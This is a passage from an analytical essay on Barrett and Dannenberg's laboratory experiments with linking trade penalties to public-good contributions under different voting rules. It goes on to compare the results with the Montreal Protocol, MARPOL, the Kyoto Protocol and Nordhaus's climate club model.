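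The High version is more dangerous in another way. If a group is unanimous, linking makes no difference to what it earns: all five players get 17 in High and 9 in Low when nobody contributes, and 22 and 14 when everybody does. The cost comes when a group splits, because every contributor is then in a trade war with every free rider. The group averages follow from the two payoff tables:

| Players who contribute | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
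| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High, unlinked | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| High, linked | 17 | 13.2 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 16.2 | 22 |
| Low, unlinked | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| Low, linked | 9 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 9.6 | 11.4 | 14 |

In High, a linked group with four contributors out of five earns less on average than one with none. In Low, a split group loses little at worst, and one with three contributors does slightly better than one with none. So groups in Low find it harder to reach full cooperation, but they lose less than groups in High when they fall short of it.

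Standard theory predicts that players will behave the same way in both versions, since both are tipping games with the same two stable outcomes. Barrett and Dannenberg suspected that the tipping point would still matter to real players. *Human Cooperation to Protect the Global Commons*, the European Union's CORDIS report on the project that funded the experiment, does link larger gains from trade to a better chance of success.

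### Who decides whether to link

In the game described so far, each country decides for itself and risks losing out if too few others follow. Barrett and Dannenberg also modelled a treaty with an entry-into-force threshold, set just above the tipping point. Countries first decide whether to sign. If the number of signatories reaches the threshold, they must contribute and tax the goods of non-contributors, and the remaining countries then choose what to do.

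In the High version, the threshold is three. Once three players must contribute, each of the other two gets 17 or 22 by contributing and 14 or 13 by holding back, depending on what the other does, so both should contribute. In the Low version, the threshold is four, and the fifth player gets 14 by contributing and 13 by holding back. If players follow these incentives, everyone contributes whenever the treaty takes effect.

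That conclusion depends on the outsiders acting in their own interest. If two outsiders in High held back against their own interest, the three signatories would get 12 each, less than the 17 they would get if nobody contributed in the unlinked game. A single holdout in Low would leave four signatories with 11 each, which is still more than 9.

The treaty also depends on signatories keeping their word. Barrett and Dannenberg consider this a weaker assumption than Nordhaus's ban on retaliation. International law obliges countries to carry out treaties they have joined once those treaties are in force, whereas Nordhaus's assumption requires every country to give up retaliation, including those that never join the club. Barrett argued in earlier work that the main difficulty is getting countries to join a treaty, not getting members to comply.

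In the laboratory, groups voted on whether to play the linked game under one of three rules:

| Rule | Votes needed to link | Must those who voted for the link contribute? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral | 1 of 5 | No |
| Majority | 3 of 5 in High, 4 of 5 in Low | No |
| Multilateral | 3 of 5 in High, 4 of 5 in Low | Yes, for the next five rounds |

Unilateral represents countries acting on their own. One player's vote was enough to move all five players into the linked game, and that player didn't have to contribute afterwards.

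Multilateral differs from Unilateral in both the number of votes and the commitment. To separate the two effects, Barrett and Dannenberg added the Majority treatment, which changes only the number of votes. They compare it to a decision by the parties to the United Nations climate convention, which can pass with three quarters of the votes if consensus fails but doesn't legally bind anyone.

Under Multilateral, players who had voted against the link could choose freely whether to contribute. Any who contributed anyway were treated like members, as a country might be if it followed a treaty without joining it. Supporters could leave only by voting against the link in a later phase. Barrett and Dannenberg modelled this rule on the notice of withdrawal that treaties usually require. For example, the United States announced in June 2017 that it would leave the Paris Agreement, but its withdrawal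 couldn't take effect before November 2020.

### How the sessions ran

The participants were 600 undergraduates at two German universities. Combining the three voting rules with the two payoff versions gave six treatments, each with 20 groups of five. Each student took part in only one treatment. As in the first experiment, groups stayed together, players were anonymous and votes were public.

Each session had five phases of five rounds. All groups played the unlinked game in the first phase, so participants had experience of the dilemma before voting. They voted at the start of each of the four remaining phases. After each round, they saw what every member of their group had done.

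The instructions never mentioned trade or public goods. In every round, each student received a red card and a black card and handed one in. Red meant contributing and black meant not contributing, but the students knew the cards only by their colours and payoffs. They saw only the combined payoff tables for games A and B, not the separate payoffs from trade and the public good.

Students in the Multilateral treatments saw a shorter table for the linked game, because the experimenters left out combinations that the commitment made impossible. In High, the lowest payoff in that table was 12, while under the other two rules a player could get 2. The commitment removed the worst outcomes, but the shorter table may also have made the linked game look safer at a glance.

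Students played 25 rounds and received €1 for every 25 tokens, so a student's average payoff in tokens per round equaled their total earnings in euros. In High, each student would earn €17 if their group never contributed and €22 if it always did. In Low, the amounts were €9 and €14.

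## What happened when groups could link trade to the public good

Most groups that linked trade to the public good ended up better off. When a single player could impose the link, nearly all groups tried it early, but many failed. Groups took longer to adopt the link when a majority had to vote for it and then contribute, but they hardly ever failed after adopting it.

In the first phase, when every group had to play the unlinked game, players contributed 40 to 49 per cent of the time, depending on the treatment. They earned about 19 tokens a round in High and 11 in Low. The table gives results after the first and last of the four votes. Its contributions and payoffs are for linked groups only, where full cooperation would have earned players 22 tokens in High and 14 in Low. Each treatment had 20 groups, so one group is 5 per cent. The figures come from the 2019 working paper by Barrett and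 Dannenberg.

| Treatment | Groups linked, first vote | Groups linked, last vote | Contributions, first vote | Contributions, last vote | Payoff, first vote | Payoff, last vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral, High | 80% | 80% | 85% | 94% | 18.9 | 21.7 |
| Majority, High | 35% | 85% | 97% | 97% | 21.2 | 21.4 |
| Multilateral, High | 50% | 95% | 98% | 99% | 21.4 | 21.6 |
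| Unilateral, Low | 100% | 75% | 58% | 72% | 10.8 | 12.4 |
| Majority, Low | 25% | 40% | 86% | 90% | 12.4 | 13.2 |
| Multilateral, Low | 40% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 14.0 | 14.0 |

Groups that stayed in the unlinked game followed the same pattern as the dilemma groups in the first experiment. By the last phase, they were mostly contributing between 17 and 25 per cent of the time.

### When one player could impose the link

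Under the Unilateral rule, 19 of the 20 High groups tried linkage at least once. Fifteen of them coordinated very well and four failed. In Low, all 20 groups linked at the first vote, but fewer than half coordinated successfully. (The working paper's conclusion puts the failure rate at half.)

Some of this apparent early enthusiasm comes from the voting rule. If each player independently has a one in four chance of voting for the link, a group of five has a 76 per cent chance of at least one vote in favour, a 10 per cent chance of at least three and a 2 per cent chance of at least four. With the same opinions, most groups would therefore play the linked game under Unilateral, and very few would under either of the other rules.

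So a Unilateral group could end up in the linked game even if four of its members had voted against it. In the first round after a group first linked, players who had voted against the link were less likely to contribute than those who had voted for it, by 29 percentage points in High and 36 in Low. These estimates control for how cooperative the player and the rest of the group had been at the start of the session. The other members could also infer little from a single vote for the link about whether it would work, because the person who cast that vote needed three others to contribute in High and four in Low.

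Early attempts at linking raised contributions but not average payoffs. After the first vote in High, linked groups contributed 85 per cent of the time and unlinked groups 37 per cent, yet both averaged 18.9 tokens. With free trade guaranteed, contributions of 85 per cent would have paid about 21.3 tokens, but trade barriers between contributors and free riders cancelled the whole gain. In Low, where every group linked, contributions rose from 46 per cent in the first phase to 58 per cent in the second, but the average payoff fell from 11.3 to 10.8 tokens.

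From the third phase onwards, linked groups in High earned more than unlinked ones, though the difference was only weakly significant in the fourth phase. In Low the difference was never significant, even in the last phase, when linked groups averaged 12.4 tokens and unlinked groups 9.9. The test in Low could easily miss a real advantage, because only five groups were unlinked and payoffs varied a great deal among the linked groups, which included both successes and failures.

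Under Unilateral, linked groups contributed significantly more in High than in Low in all four phases. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute this difference to the tipping point. They note that in other experiments, where a group must collect a minimum amount to receive a public good, groups succeed more often when the minimum is lower.

The payoff tables suggest how this might work. If four players in a linked group contribute and one doesn't, each contributor in High gets 17 and would get only 14 by stopping. In Low, each gets 11 and would get 12 by stopping. One refusal therefore gives the other four a reason to stop in Low, whereas in High it takes two.

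Players in Low therefore had to trust everyone in the group. When a group first linked, the other four players' cooperation in the first round strongly predicted whether a player contributed in Low, but was not a significant predictor in High.

Despite these odds, all 20 Low groups tried linkage straight away. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest they did so because one vote was enough, and perhaps also because players had less to lose from failure in Low. A player who contributes alone in the linked game gets 2 tokens in either version, but by holding back would have received 17 in High and only 9 in Low.

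### Why failed groups rarely recovered

Barrett and Dannenberg count 18 cases of coordination failure in the two Unilateral treatments. In 15 of them, the group either linked again and failed again, or returned to the unlinked game.

The voting rule probably made recovery harder. Since one vote was enough to link, a group could return to the unlinked game only if all five members voted for it. One member could keep a discouraged group in the linked game without contributing. The group also couldn't easily make a fresh start within the linked game, because another vote to link committed nobody to contributing and might come from the same person as the last one.

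Groups in the first experiment that failed in a compulsory tipping game also never returned to it, but they at least no longer had to play it once a majority rejected it.

Linking late did much less harm than failing to link. Multilateral groups that didn't link at the first vote still had a good chance of doing so later. Barrett and Dannenberg found that the chance became small only for groups that had played the unlinked game in all of the first four phases.

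The laboratory results may well understate how much a failed attempt to link trade to the public good would harm countries. A group that abandoned the link got free trade back immediately, because the experimenters guaranteed it in the unlinked game. Countries that had raised tariffs against one another might not lower them so readily. Barrett and Dannenberg avoid calling their coordination failures trade wars because they assumed, without testing, that players would trade freely without the link. They do think failed linkage could lead to a trade war, and they recommend studying that possibility.

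### When supporters had to contribute

Under the Multilateral rule, 10 of the 20 High groups and 8 of the 20 Low groups linked trade to the public good at the first vote. By the last vote, the numbers had risen to 19 and 15, which included every group that had ever tried linkage.

Linked groups contributed between 97 and 100 per cent of the time in every phase. The design guaranteed much of this. The supporters' commitment alone kept contributions at 60 per cent or more in High and 80 per cent or more in Low, and the minimum was higher if more than the required number voted for the link. Barrett and Dannenberg wrote in their 2018 summary of the experiment that the risk of a trade war under this rule was very low "by design".

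The near-perfect contributions are therefore no evidence that people became more willing to cooperate. The players who had voted against the link offer a better test, because they could still hold back. When the link passed by a bare majority, there were two such players in High and one in Low. They had good reason to contribute once the others were committed, and few refused. In High, refusals made up only 2 per cent of all choices in linked groups after the first vote, and in Low there were none. An outvoted player in Low gained only 1 token by contributing and could have held back out of annoyance, so this result wasn't obvious in advance.

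With supporters committed, linked Multilateral groups contributed about as much in Low as in High, so the tipping point no longer made a measurable difference. In High, where there was enough variation to test it, a player's earlier generosity no longer predicted whether they contributed when the group first linked.

The rule also affected who voted for the link. Under Unilateral, players who had contributed in the first round of the session were more likely to vote for it, by 19 percentage points in High and 17 in Low, although the evidence is weak. Under Multilateral, a player's own first-round contribution made no significant difference, but the other players' contributions did. In High, a player whose four partners had all contributed in that round was 56 percentage points less likely to vote for the link than one whose partners had all contributed nothing. In Low, the estimated difference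 is 33 points and is less certain.

So most of the people who wanted a binding link had reason to expect cooperation to break down without one. As in the first experiment, early cooperation in the dilemma could delay the switch to a better arrangement.

### Separating the vote from the commitment

The Majority treatments, with a majority vote but no commitment, make it possible to look at the two parts of the Multilateral rule separately.

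Requiring more votes made groups less likely to link, but those that did link tended to contribute more. At the first vote in High, 35 per cent of groups linked under Majority, compared with 80 per cent under Unilateral. In Low, the figures were 25 and 100 per cent. Linked groups in High contributed 97 per cent under Majority and 85 per cent under Unilateral. In Low, they contributed 86 and 58 per cent, though with so few linked groups this difference isn't statistically significant. The two effects roughly cancelled out, and average payoffs across all groups, linked or not, did not differ significantly between Majority and Unilateral in any phase.

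Adding the commitment made less difference in High than in Low. In High, linked groups under Majority already contributed 97 to 99 per cent of the time, which left little room for improvement. By the last vote, 17 Majority groups and 19 Multilateral groups had linked. Multilateral groups earned significantly more than Majority groups in only one of the four phases.

In Low, linkage never really caught on without the commitment:

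| Share of Low groups that linked | Vote 1 | Vote 2 | Vote 3 | Vote 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority | 25% | 45% | 45% | 40% |
| Multilateral | 40% | 60% | 65% | 75% |

Both rules required four votes out of five and differed only in the commitment, so the number of votes required can't explain the gap this time. The gap at the last vote falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.054), but Multilateral groups also earned significantly more after the second and fourth votes.

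Players in Low had good reason to value the commitment. Suppose four players have voted for the link and the fifth has not. Without a commitment, each of the four would earn more by stopping their contributions, and each knows that the other three have the same temptation. A supporter who keeps contributing after everyone else stops gets 2 tokens. With the commitment, none of the four can stop, so a supporter gets at least 11.

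Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that a multilateral agreement helps because it assures countries of how its members will behave once it is in force. They consider the chance to express preferences and expectations through a vote much less important.

Their conclusion fits the Low results better than the High ones. In High, Majority groups that linked did almost as well with a vote alone. In the first experiment, whose B-8 game had the same tipping point, no group that had voted from the start failed after choosing the tipping game. A public majority vote alone seems to give people enough confidence when the group can succeed with one holdout, but much less when everyone must contribute.

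Barrett and Dannenberg go a little further in the abstract of the 2022 article, where they write that success requires both agreement by a majority and commitment by that majority. The six treatments in the working paper directly test only the need for commitment. A majority without commitment did no better than Unilateral, but no treatment had commitment without a majority, such as a rule under which one player can impose the link and must then contribute. Theory gives good reason to doubt that such a rule would work, because the lone supporter would get 2 tokens if nobody followed. But the experiment can't rule out that a player who visibly accepted that risk might persuade others to join.

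### Why some groups never linked

Six of the 40 Multilateral groups never linked, one in High and five in Low. In theory, their members had nothing to lose by voting for the link.

Barrett and Dannenberg explain the reluctance by what they call naive expectations. A player with these expectations thinks that anyone free to choose will in effect toss a coin, whichever game the group is playing. In High, if this player and two others vote for the link, one of the remaining two will contribute on average, and the player gets 17. In the unlinked game, the player could expect 21 by not contributing while the other four toss coins. The corresponding figures for Low are 12.5 and 13, so the unlinked game looks better to this player in both versions.

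Only the linked game gives the last one or two players a reason to contribute, so we should not expect people to behave the same way in both games. After the first vote in High, linked Multilateral groups averaged 21.4 tokens and unlinked ones averaged 18.6.

Answers to a questionnaire at the end of the session fit this explanation. Multilateral players who had never played the linked game reported no significant difference in how they expected others to behave in the two games, while those who had played it did report a difference. But only 30 people, in six groups, had never played it, too few to rule out a moderate difference in their expectations. As in the first experiment, those who had played the linked game had also seen it succeed before they answered, and Barrett and Dannenberg acknowledge that the answers don't establish causality.

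Some members of these groups may not have been naive. In Low, the link needed four votes, so two opponents could block it even if the other three members voted for it every time. In High, blocking it took three opponents. This difference probably partly explains why five of the six groups were in Low. A demanding threshold protects supporters from linking with too few partners, but it also lets a small minority keep everyone in the dilemma.

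### What each rule was worth

Groups chose whether to link but did not choose their voting rule, so the safest comparison is between all groups under one rule and all groups under another. The next table shows average payoffs over the four phases that followed a vote, weighting the working paper's figures by the number of groups in each game.

| Average payoff of all groups | Unilateral | Majority | Multilateral |
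| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High (nobody contributes 17, everybody 22) | 20.3 | 20.4 | 21.0 |
| Low (nobody contributes 9, everybody 14) | 11.4 | 11.4 | 12.4 |

In Low, Multilateral groups earned more than Unilateral groups in all four phases, although the evidence is strong only for the first. In High, earnings did not differ significantly in any phase. Unilateral groups in High succeeded about four times out of five, and they started early. Half of the Multilateral groups spent at least one more phase in the unlinked game, which cost each member about 3 tokens a round. Multilateral's lead of 0.7 tokens in High may be real but too small to detect with only 20 groups per treatment.

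According to the 2022 abstract, the experiment confirms the "superiority of the multilateral approach". This is true of average payoffs in Low, but not clearly in High. The stronger argument for the multilateral rule in High is that, among the quarter of groups with the lowest payoffs in each treatment, those under Multilateral earned significantly more than those under Unilateral. The same was true in Low.

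The reason is that the weakest groups linked late or not at all under Multilateral, but linked without enough contributors under Unilateral. In High, linking without enough contributors loses far more tokens. A linked group with only two contributors averages 11.8 tokens, whereas a group that never links averages at least 17. In Low, groups lost less per round from a failed link, but links failed more often. Groups that hadn't linked could also try to link at the next vote, usually with a fair chance of success, while most groups whose link had failed kept doing badly.

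Countries can choose how they decide whether to link trade to the public good, but they can't choose how much they gain from trade, and they may not know that amount precisely. In their 2018 summary, Barrett and Dannenberg recommend the multilateral rule for that situation. The rule helps most if the gains from trade turn out to be low and does little harm if they turn out to be high.

These results don't show how much groups gained from being able to link, because no treatment kept groups in the unlinked game throughout. Contributions fell over time in groups that stayed in that game, which suggests that even the patchy results of Unilateral were better than no link. But these groups had chosen to stay, so they may differ from groups given no choice. *Climate clubs in the laboratory* (Casari and Tavoni 2024) did include such a baseline. Its players paid to punish free riders and could be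 punished in return. A climate club raised contributions from 44 to 56 per cent but reduced average earnings from 14.8 to 13.7 points.

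## Three environmental treaties compared with the experiments

In their 2015 working paper, Barrett and Dannenberg compared three environmental treaties to the games in their first experiment. They compared the Montreal Protocol to B-10, the tipping game that could pay as much as full cooperation in the dilemma. They compared MARPOL, a treaty against pollution from ships, to the less attractive B-8, and the Kyoto Protocol on climate change to the dilemma.

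### How the Montreal Protocol treated outsiders

Governments agreed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy ozone. The original text required members to freeze their consumption of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998 (United Nations, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1987). The actual fall was larger, with production and consumption of CFCs dropping by more than 80 per cent within a decade (Dugoua, 2021).

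The 1987 text restricted trade with outsiders in stages:

| Trade with outsiders | What members had to do | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imports of the chemicals | Ban them | Within a year of the treaty taking effect |
| Imports of products containing the chemicals | List the products, then ban them | List within three years, ban within a year of the list taking effect |
| Imports of products made with the chemicals but not containing them | Decide whether a ban was feasible | Within five years |
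| Exports of the chemicals by developing countries | Stop them | From 1993 |
| Exports of the chemicals by other members | Count them as the exporter's own consumption | From 1993 |

An industrialized member could therefore still sell CFCs to outsiders, but every tonne it sold used up part of its own allowance. The current wording of *Article 4*, on the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) website, bans those exports too.

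Members could keep importing from an outsider if they determined at a meeting that it was complying fully with the treaty's limits. A country could therefore escape the penalty by complying without joining. The Multilateral treatment in the second experiment had the same feature.

Members have since added more chemicals to the treaty. Under the current wording, a member that hasn't accepted the limits on a chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical, so each addition makes countries choose again between accepting the limits and losing the trade. The prospect of more trade may also encourage countries to accept the limits. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that trade liberalization was associated with faster ratification of the amendments.

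The treaty also could not enter into force until it had at least 11 ratifications, from countries or regional organizations that together accounted for at least two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals in 1986. Barrett and Dannenberg connect this threshold with the tipping point. Two thirds lies between the three fifths and four fifths of players that the Multilateral rule required. But the treaty's two thirds was a share of consumption, so large users had far more weight than small ones, whereas all players in the laboratory counted equally.

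Mexico was the first to ratify the Montreal Protocol, on 31 March 1988, and the United States followed three weeks later. Neither had any obligations until the treaty took effect on 1 January 1989, by which time 29 states and the European Economic Community had ratified. Thirteen of those states ratified in the second half of December 1988. Ten of the 13 belonged to the Community, whose members could meet the consumption limits jointly only if all of them joined. This gave them a reason to ratify together that was unrelated to the trade ban, so the December rush was not necessarily tipping.

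Since then the number of ratifications has reached 197, and no state has withdrawn, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026).

### Whether early members brought in others

In *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (2016), the economist Ulrich Wagner used ratification dates to estimate how much countries influenced one another. In his model, each government decides in every period whether to join a treaty, and the net benefit of joining grows over time. Other countries' decisions can speed up or delay its own. Ratifications are strategic complements if each new member makes joining more attractive, and strategic substitutes if each new member makes it more tempting to stay out and free ride.

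According to *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of research on why countries ratify environmental treaties, Wagner tested this with a survival model containing spatial lags. A survival model estimates how likely a country is to ratify at each moment, given that it hasn't yet done so. A spatial lag adds up other countries' ratifications, giving more weight to countries with closer ties to the one in question, for example through trade. Wagner also changed parts of his model to see which ties mattered.

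He found that ratification of the Montreal Protocol by some countries strongly encouraged others to ratify, bringing ratification forward by an average of 208 days, or 12 per cent. The survey lists three channels for this effect: economic dependence and trade, reputation and links to other issues, and fairness. Trade seems to have had the strongest effect. The survey separately credits trade relationships with an 11 per cent reduction in the time to ratification.

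Barrett and Dannenberg read Wagner's result as demonstrating that, because of the trade ban, early ratifications caused later ones. The figures imply only that the influence of other countries shortened the average time to ratify from a little under five years to a little over four. This difference in timing can't establish that countries would otherwise have stayed out permanently.

The influence of trading partners is also hard to attribute to the ban. Every outsider faced the same ban, so Wagner could not compare them with countries that faced none, and trading partners may affect one another in other ways. Bellelli and his co-authors describe Sauquet's study of the Kyoto Protocol, in which trading partners influenced ratification even though that treaty had no trade ban.

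However, a study by Neumayer in the same survey gives the ban some support. It covers six treaties and 175 countries, and finds that a country's level of trade helped predict ratification only for the three treaties that restrict trade, among them the Montreal Protocol. The treaties differ in many other ways, but one would expect this pattern if trade restrictions gave trading countries a reason to join.

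### Other reasons countries may have joined

Several things besides the trade ban helped the treaty succeed. Some large American firms were developing and patenting substitutes for CFCs before the treaty, and *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* argues that they saw an advantage in spreading the new chemicals worldwide. Countries also stood to gain a great deal at home from protecting the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation that causes skin cancer.

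Either factor could have removed the dilemma without any trade ban. In the laboratory, a contribution cost a player 5 tokens and returned 2 to that player. If cheap substitutes had reduced the cost to 1, or if the player's own benefit had been 6, everyone would have contributed whatever the others did. Bellelli and his co-authors cite a study by Beron and colleagues that found only weak incentives to free ride on the Montreal Protocol. This could be because the ban had removed the incentive or because it had always been weak.

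Poorer countries had further reasons to join. Under the 1987 text, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person could postpone its cuts by ten years. Members also promised to help such countries obtain substitutes, and a Multilateral Fund later paid for their transition. A developing country that joined early therefore kept its access to trade and gained access to aid while putting off most of the cost. *Who will win the ozone game*, a game-theoretic analysis, described the ten-year delay as a source of instability, though no country has yet left. Bellelli and colleagues report that, in larger samples of treaties, those that offer poorer countries money or technical help attract more ratifications.

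Wagner's method can deal with part of this problem. His model lets the benefit of joining grow over time, so it can account for more countries ratifying simply because substitutes were becoming cheaper. The complementarity he found is in addition to that trend. But if closely linked economies gained access to substitutes at about the same time, they might have ratified together without influencing one another, which is difficult to rule out from ratification dates alone.

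His estimates also cannot show how much the ban, the money and the substitutes each contributed to the treaty's success, or how many countries would have joined without the ban. These causes may not be separable. For instance, a ban on trade in CFCs enlarges the market for substitutes, which gives firms a reason to improve them. *From Particles to Policy* (2026) attributes the success to a combination of trade restrictions, the Multilateral Fund and limits on quantities that governments could measure.

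The comparison with B-10 also has weaknesses. Barrett and Dannenberg base it partly on cost. The Montreal Protocol limited CFCs but let each country choose its own substitutes, so countries didn't have to accept a second-best solution in return for enforcement. They also write that negotiators chose the tipping approach "right from the start", as 11 of the 20 groups did. But the first ozone treaty was the Vienna Convention of 1985, which mainly committed countries to research and left binding limits for later.

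The second experiment matches the Montreal Protocol less well, because the experiment's trade barriers covered all trade and outsiders always retaliated. Montreal's ban covered only ozone-depleting chemicals and some products containing them. Members were giving up the chemicals anyway, so an outsider could gain little by refusing to trade them. An outsider could still have retaliated against other goods, but the narrow ban gave it less reason to. Montreal's success is therefore weak evidence that a broad trade penalty would survive retaliation.

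### MARPOL and fifty years of discharge limits

Most oil pollution at sea once came from tankers flushing out ballast water that had mixed with oil in their tanks. Governments spent more than fifty years trying to limit these discharges. In the 1970s they changed their approach with MARPOL, the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships, which requires tankers to keep ballast water separate from oil.

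Barrett and Dannenberg quote the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, who wrote in 1994 that the new standard "was expensive both in terms of capital and the reduction to cargo-carrying capacity". Limits on discharges were cheaper and more efficient in principle, but governments had difficulty monitoring compliance. A port can inspect a tanker's equipment and turn the ship away if it doesn't meet the standard.

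This power over access to ports could make adoption tip. A country that turned away old tankers on its own would lose much of its choice of ships, and few owners would pay for new equipment to reach a single destination. As more ports impose the standard, old tankers have fewer places to go, so more owners adopt it. Other countries can then impose it without shutting out many ships. Barrett and Dannenberg report that virtually all tankers now comply.

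Barrett and Dannenberg compare the fifty-year delay with their first experiment, where groups that voted from the start chose B-8 only after disappointing results in the dilemma. The two cases are similar only in part. After every round, the groups could see exactly who had contributed, yet cooperation in the dilemma still declined. Governments had trouble finding out who was discharging oil, so their failure may owe as much to poor monitoring as to free riding. The students could also choose the tipping game from the first vote. Governments had to devise the technical standard and agree on it, so some of those fifty years may reflect the lack of a workable alternative rather than reluctance to accept one.

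Port states also had a motive that the students lacked, because a country that kept out dirty tankers protected its own coast. That direct benefit makes the threat to refuse entry more believable than a threat to tax an outsider's goods. MARPOL thus shows that a costly, checkable standard can spread when countries want to enforce it for their own sake, but it is a weaker guide to problems where they don't.

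### Kyoto and the lack of a penalty

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries. Its negotiators worked hard to keep the cost down, for example by allowing countries to trade emission permits, but they didn't agree on an effective way to enforce the limits. Under Article 18, binding consequences for members that broke the rules required an amendment, which the members never adopted.

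Such an amendment would have penalized members that missed their targets, but it would have had no effect on countries that never joined, and members could have avoided the penalty by leaving. The United States refused to ratify the protocol, Canada withdrew, and Japan stayed out of the second phase. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that the protocol had little if any overall effect on emissions.

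Countries may even have gained trade by staying out of Kyoto. Aichele and Felbermayr, whose work Bellelli and colleagues review, estimated that Kyoto reduced the exports of countries with emission limits by about 10 per cent, with the largest losses in industries that use a lot of energy. They also found that the carbon emitted in making those countries' imports rose by 8 per cent. If these estimates are right, production moved towards countries without limits, the opposite of what Montreal's trade ban was meant to achieve.

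Bellelli and colleagues suspect that the estimate for exports is too high, because industry was moving to developing countries for other reasons over the same years. China's exports alone grew from $250 billion in 2001 to $1,250 billion in 2007. But even if Kyoto had no effect on trade, a country would have lost no trade by staying out.

Kyoto's failure fits the results of the dilemma game and supports the view that emission limits alone are a weak basis for a treaty. But a tipping treaty might also have failed. Fossil fuels are so expensive to replace that such a treaty would have needed a much larger trade penalty than Montreal's, and climate negotiators, unlike the students, had no guarantee that the penalty would produce a tipping game.

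Barrett and Dannenberg saw Kyoto's failure as the kind of disappointment that pushes a group to try something else. They saw the June 2013 agreement between the United States and China to promote a reduction in hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) by amending the Montreal Protocol as a sign of the confidence that a switch requires. HFCs are greenhouse gases that don't harm the ozone layer, but members later amended the protocol to cover them, and the trade ban in UNEP's current text extends to them. Governments moved to a tipping treaty only for HFCs, which they could add to one they already had. For carbon dioxide, they replaced Kyoto with the Paris Agreement, which again relies on voluntary contributions.

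### Why three treaties cannot confirm the experiments

Barrett and Dannenberg use the treaties to interpret their results, but the cases can't serve as an independent test. In work published between 1997 and 2006, Barrett had already used trade bans and technical standards to explain the success of Montreal and MARPOL. The experiment grew out of the same theory, so its games naturally resemble these treaties. A fair test would start with all treaties that restrict trade with outsiders, including those that failed to attract members.

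*Trade Effects of Environmental Agreements* examines 2,097 environmental agreements from 1945 to 2015 and finds that 61 per cent have at least one provision related to trade. Provisions that made trade easier tended to increase trade among members relative to their trade with outsiders. Provisions that restricted trade, the kind the Montreal Protocol is known for, had no such effect on average. The study doesn't test whether either kind persuaded outsiders to join.

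The Basel Convention restricts trade in hazardous waste with non-members, yet the United States has neither joined nor challenged the restriction at the WTO. This is compatible with the theory, since the lost trade may matter less to the United States than the burden of joining. But it would be misleading to cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence that trade restrictions bring in members without also mentioning Basel.

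The evidence on participation thresholds is somewhat broader. Leinaweaver, cited by Bellelli and colleagues, studied 55 environmental agreements and found that those with a threshold tended to attract more ratifications. Negotiators might choose thresholds for treaties they already expect to be popular, so the threshold isn't necessarily the cause. In *Ratification quotas in international agreements*, Kohnz (2006) showed in a theoretical model that a higher threshold leads to lower emissions if the treaty takes effect, but makes it more likely that the treaty never does. Some Low groups under the Multilateral rule had the same problem.

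## Whether the results hold for unequal countries and costly penalties

Barrett and Dannenberg gave their students equal positions and payoffs that never changed. In the second experiment, every contributor was automatically in a trade war with every free rider, and all other trade was free. Countries would depart from these assumptions in ways that move the tipping point, though not always in the same direction.

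| Assumption in the second experiment | What may happen among countries | Effect on the tipping point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Players are equal | Some economies are far larger than others | Unknown, because it depends on who has joined |
| Members always impose the trade barriers | Some members don't | Higher |
| Outsiders always retaliate | Some outsiders don't | Lower |
| Other trade is secure | Outsiders, or members, fall out with one another | Lower if outsiders do, higher if members do |
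| The gain from free riding is fixed | It grows or shrinks | Higher if it grows, lower if it shrinks |
| There are five players | There are almost 200 countries | The same or lower as a share of countries, with an unknown effect on behaviour |

The first experiment had no trade or penalties, so only equality, fixed payoffs and group size matter for its results. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment. The directions in the table therefore come mostly from the formula behind the second experiment, and partly from computer models and one later laboratory study.

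### Nordhaus's club of unequal regions

The climate club that Nordhaus modelled in 2015 has 15 regions of very different sizes, including the United States, China, India and tropical Africa. Members adopt the same minimum carbon price and put a uniform percentage tariff on everything they import from non-members, regardless of the goods' carbon content. Nordhaus combined four carbon prices with 11 tariffs, from zero to 10 per cent.

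Without a tariff, no region joined. With one, the result depended heavily on the carbon price:

| Carbon price per tonne of CO2 | Result |
| --- | --- |
| $12.50 or $25 | All regions join at tariffs of about 2 per cent or more |
| $50 | The club achieves over 90 per cent of the possible gains at tariffs of 5 per cent or more |
| $100 | The club achieves little except at the highest tariffs, and some regions stay out even then |

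At medium tariffs, aiming for $100 produced a lower average carbon price than aiming for $50, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff.

Nordhaus illustrates the incentives with the United States deciding whether to join a club of all the other high-income countries that has a carbon price of $25 and a tariff of 4 per cent. The figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | United States joins | United States stays out |
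| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 |
| Effect of the tariffs | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| Total | 35.5 | −8.6 |

The United States would lose $8.2 billion by joining without tariffs, but it gains $44.1 billion by joining with them. Most of the difference is the $36.7 billion it earns by taxing other countries' goods, and the rest is the $15.6 billion it avoids losing. A large importer can gain from a modest tariff because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep its business. The penalty in this model is therefore profitable for the countries that impose it, so Barrett accepts that the threat would be credible if nobody retaliated.

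### If outsiders retaliate only sometimes

Nordhaus proposes amending trade law to permit the tariff and forbid retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that countries would keep to this. In the American example, if outsiders retaliated and a tariff war left the United States no better off than under free trade, the $36.7 billion gain would disappear and joining would be worth at most $7.4 billion. It would probably be worth less, since the United States could also retaliate if it stayed out.

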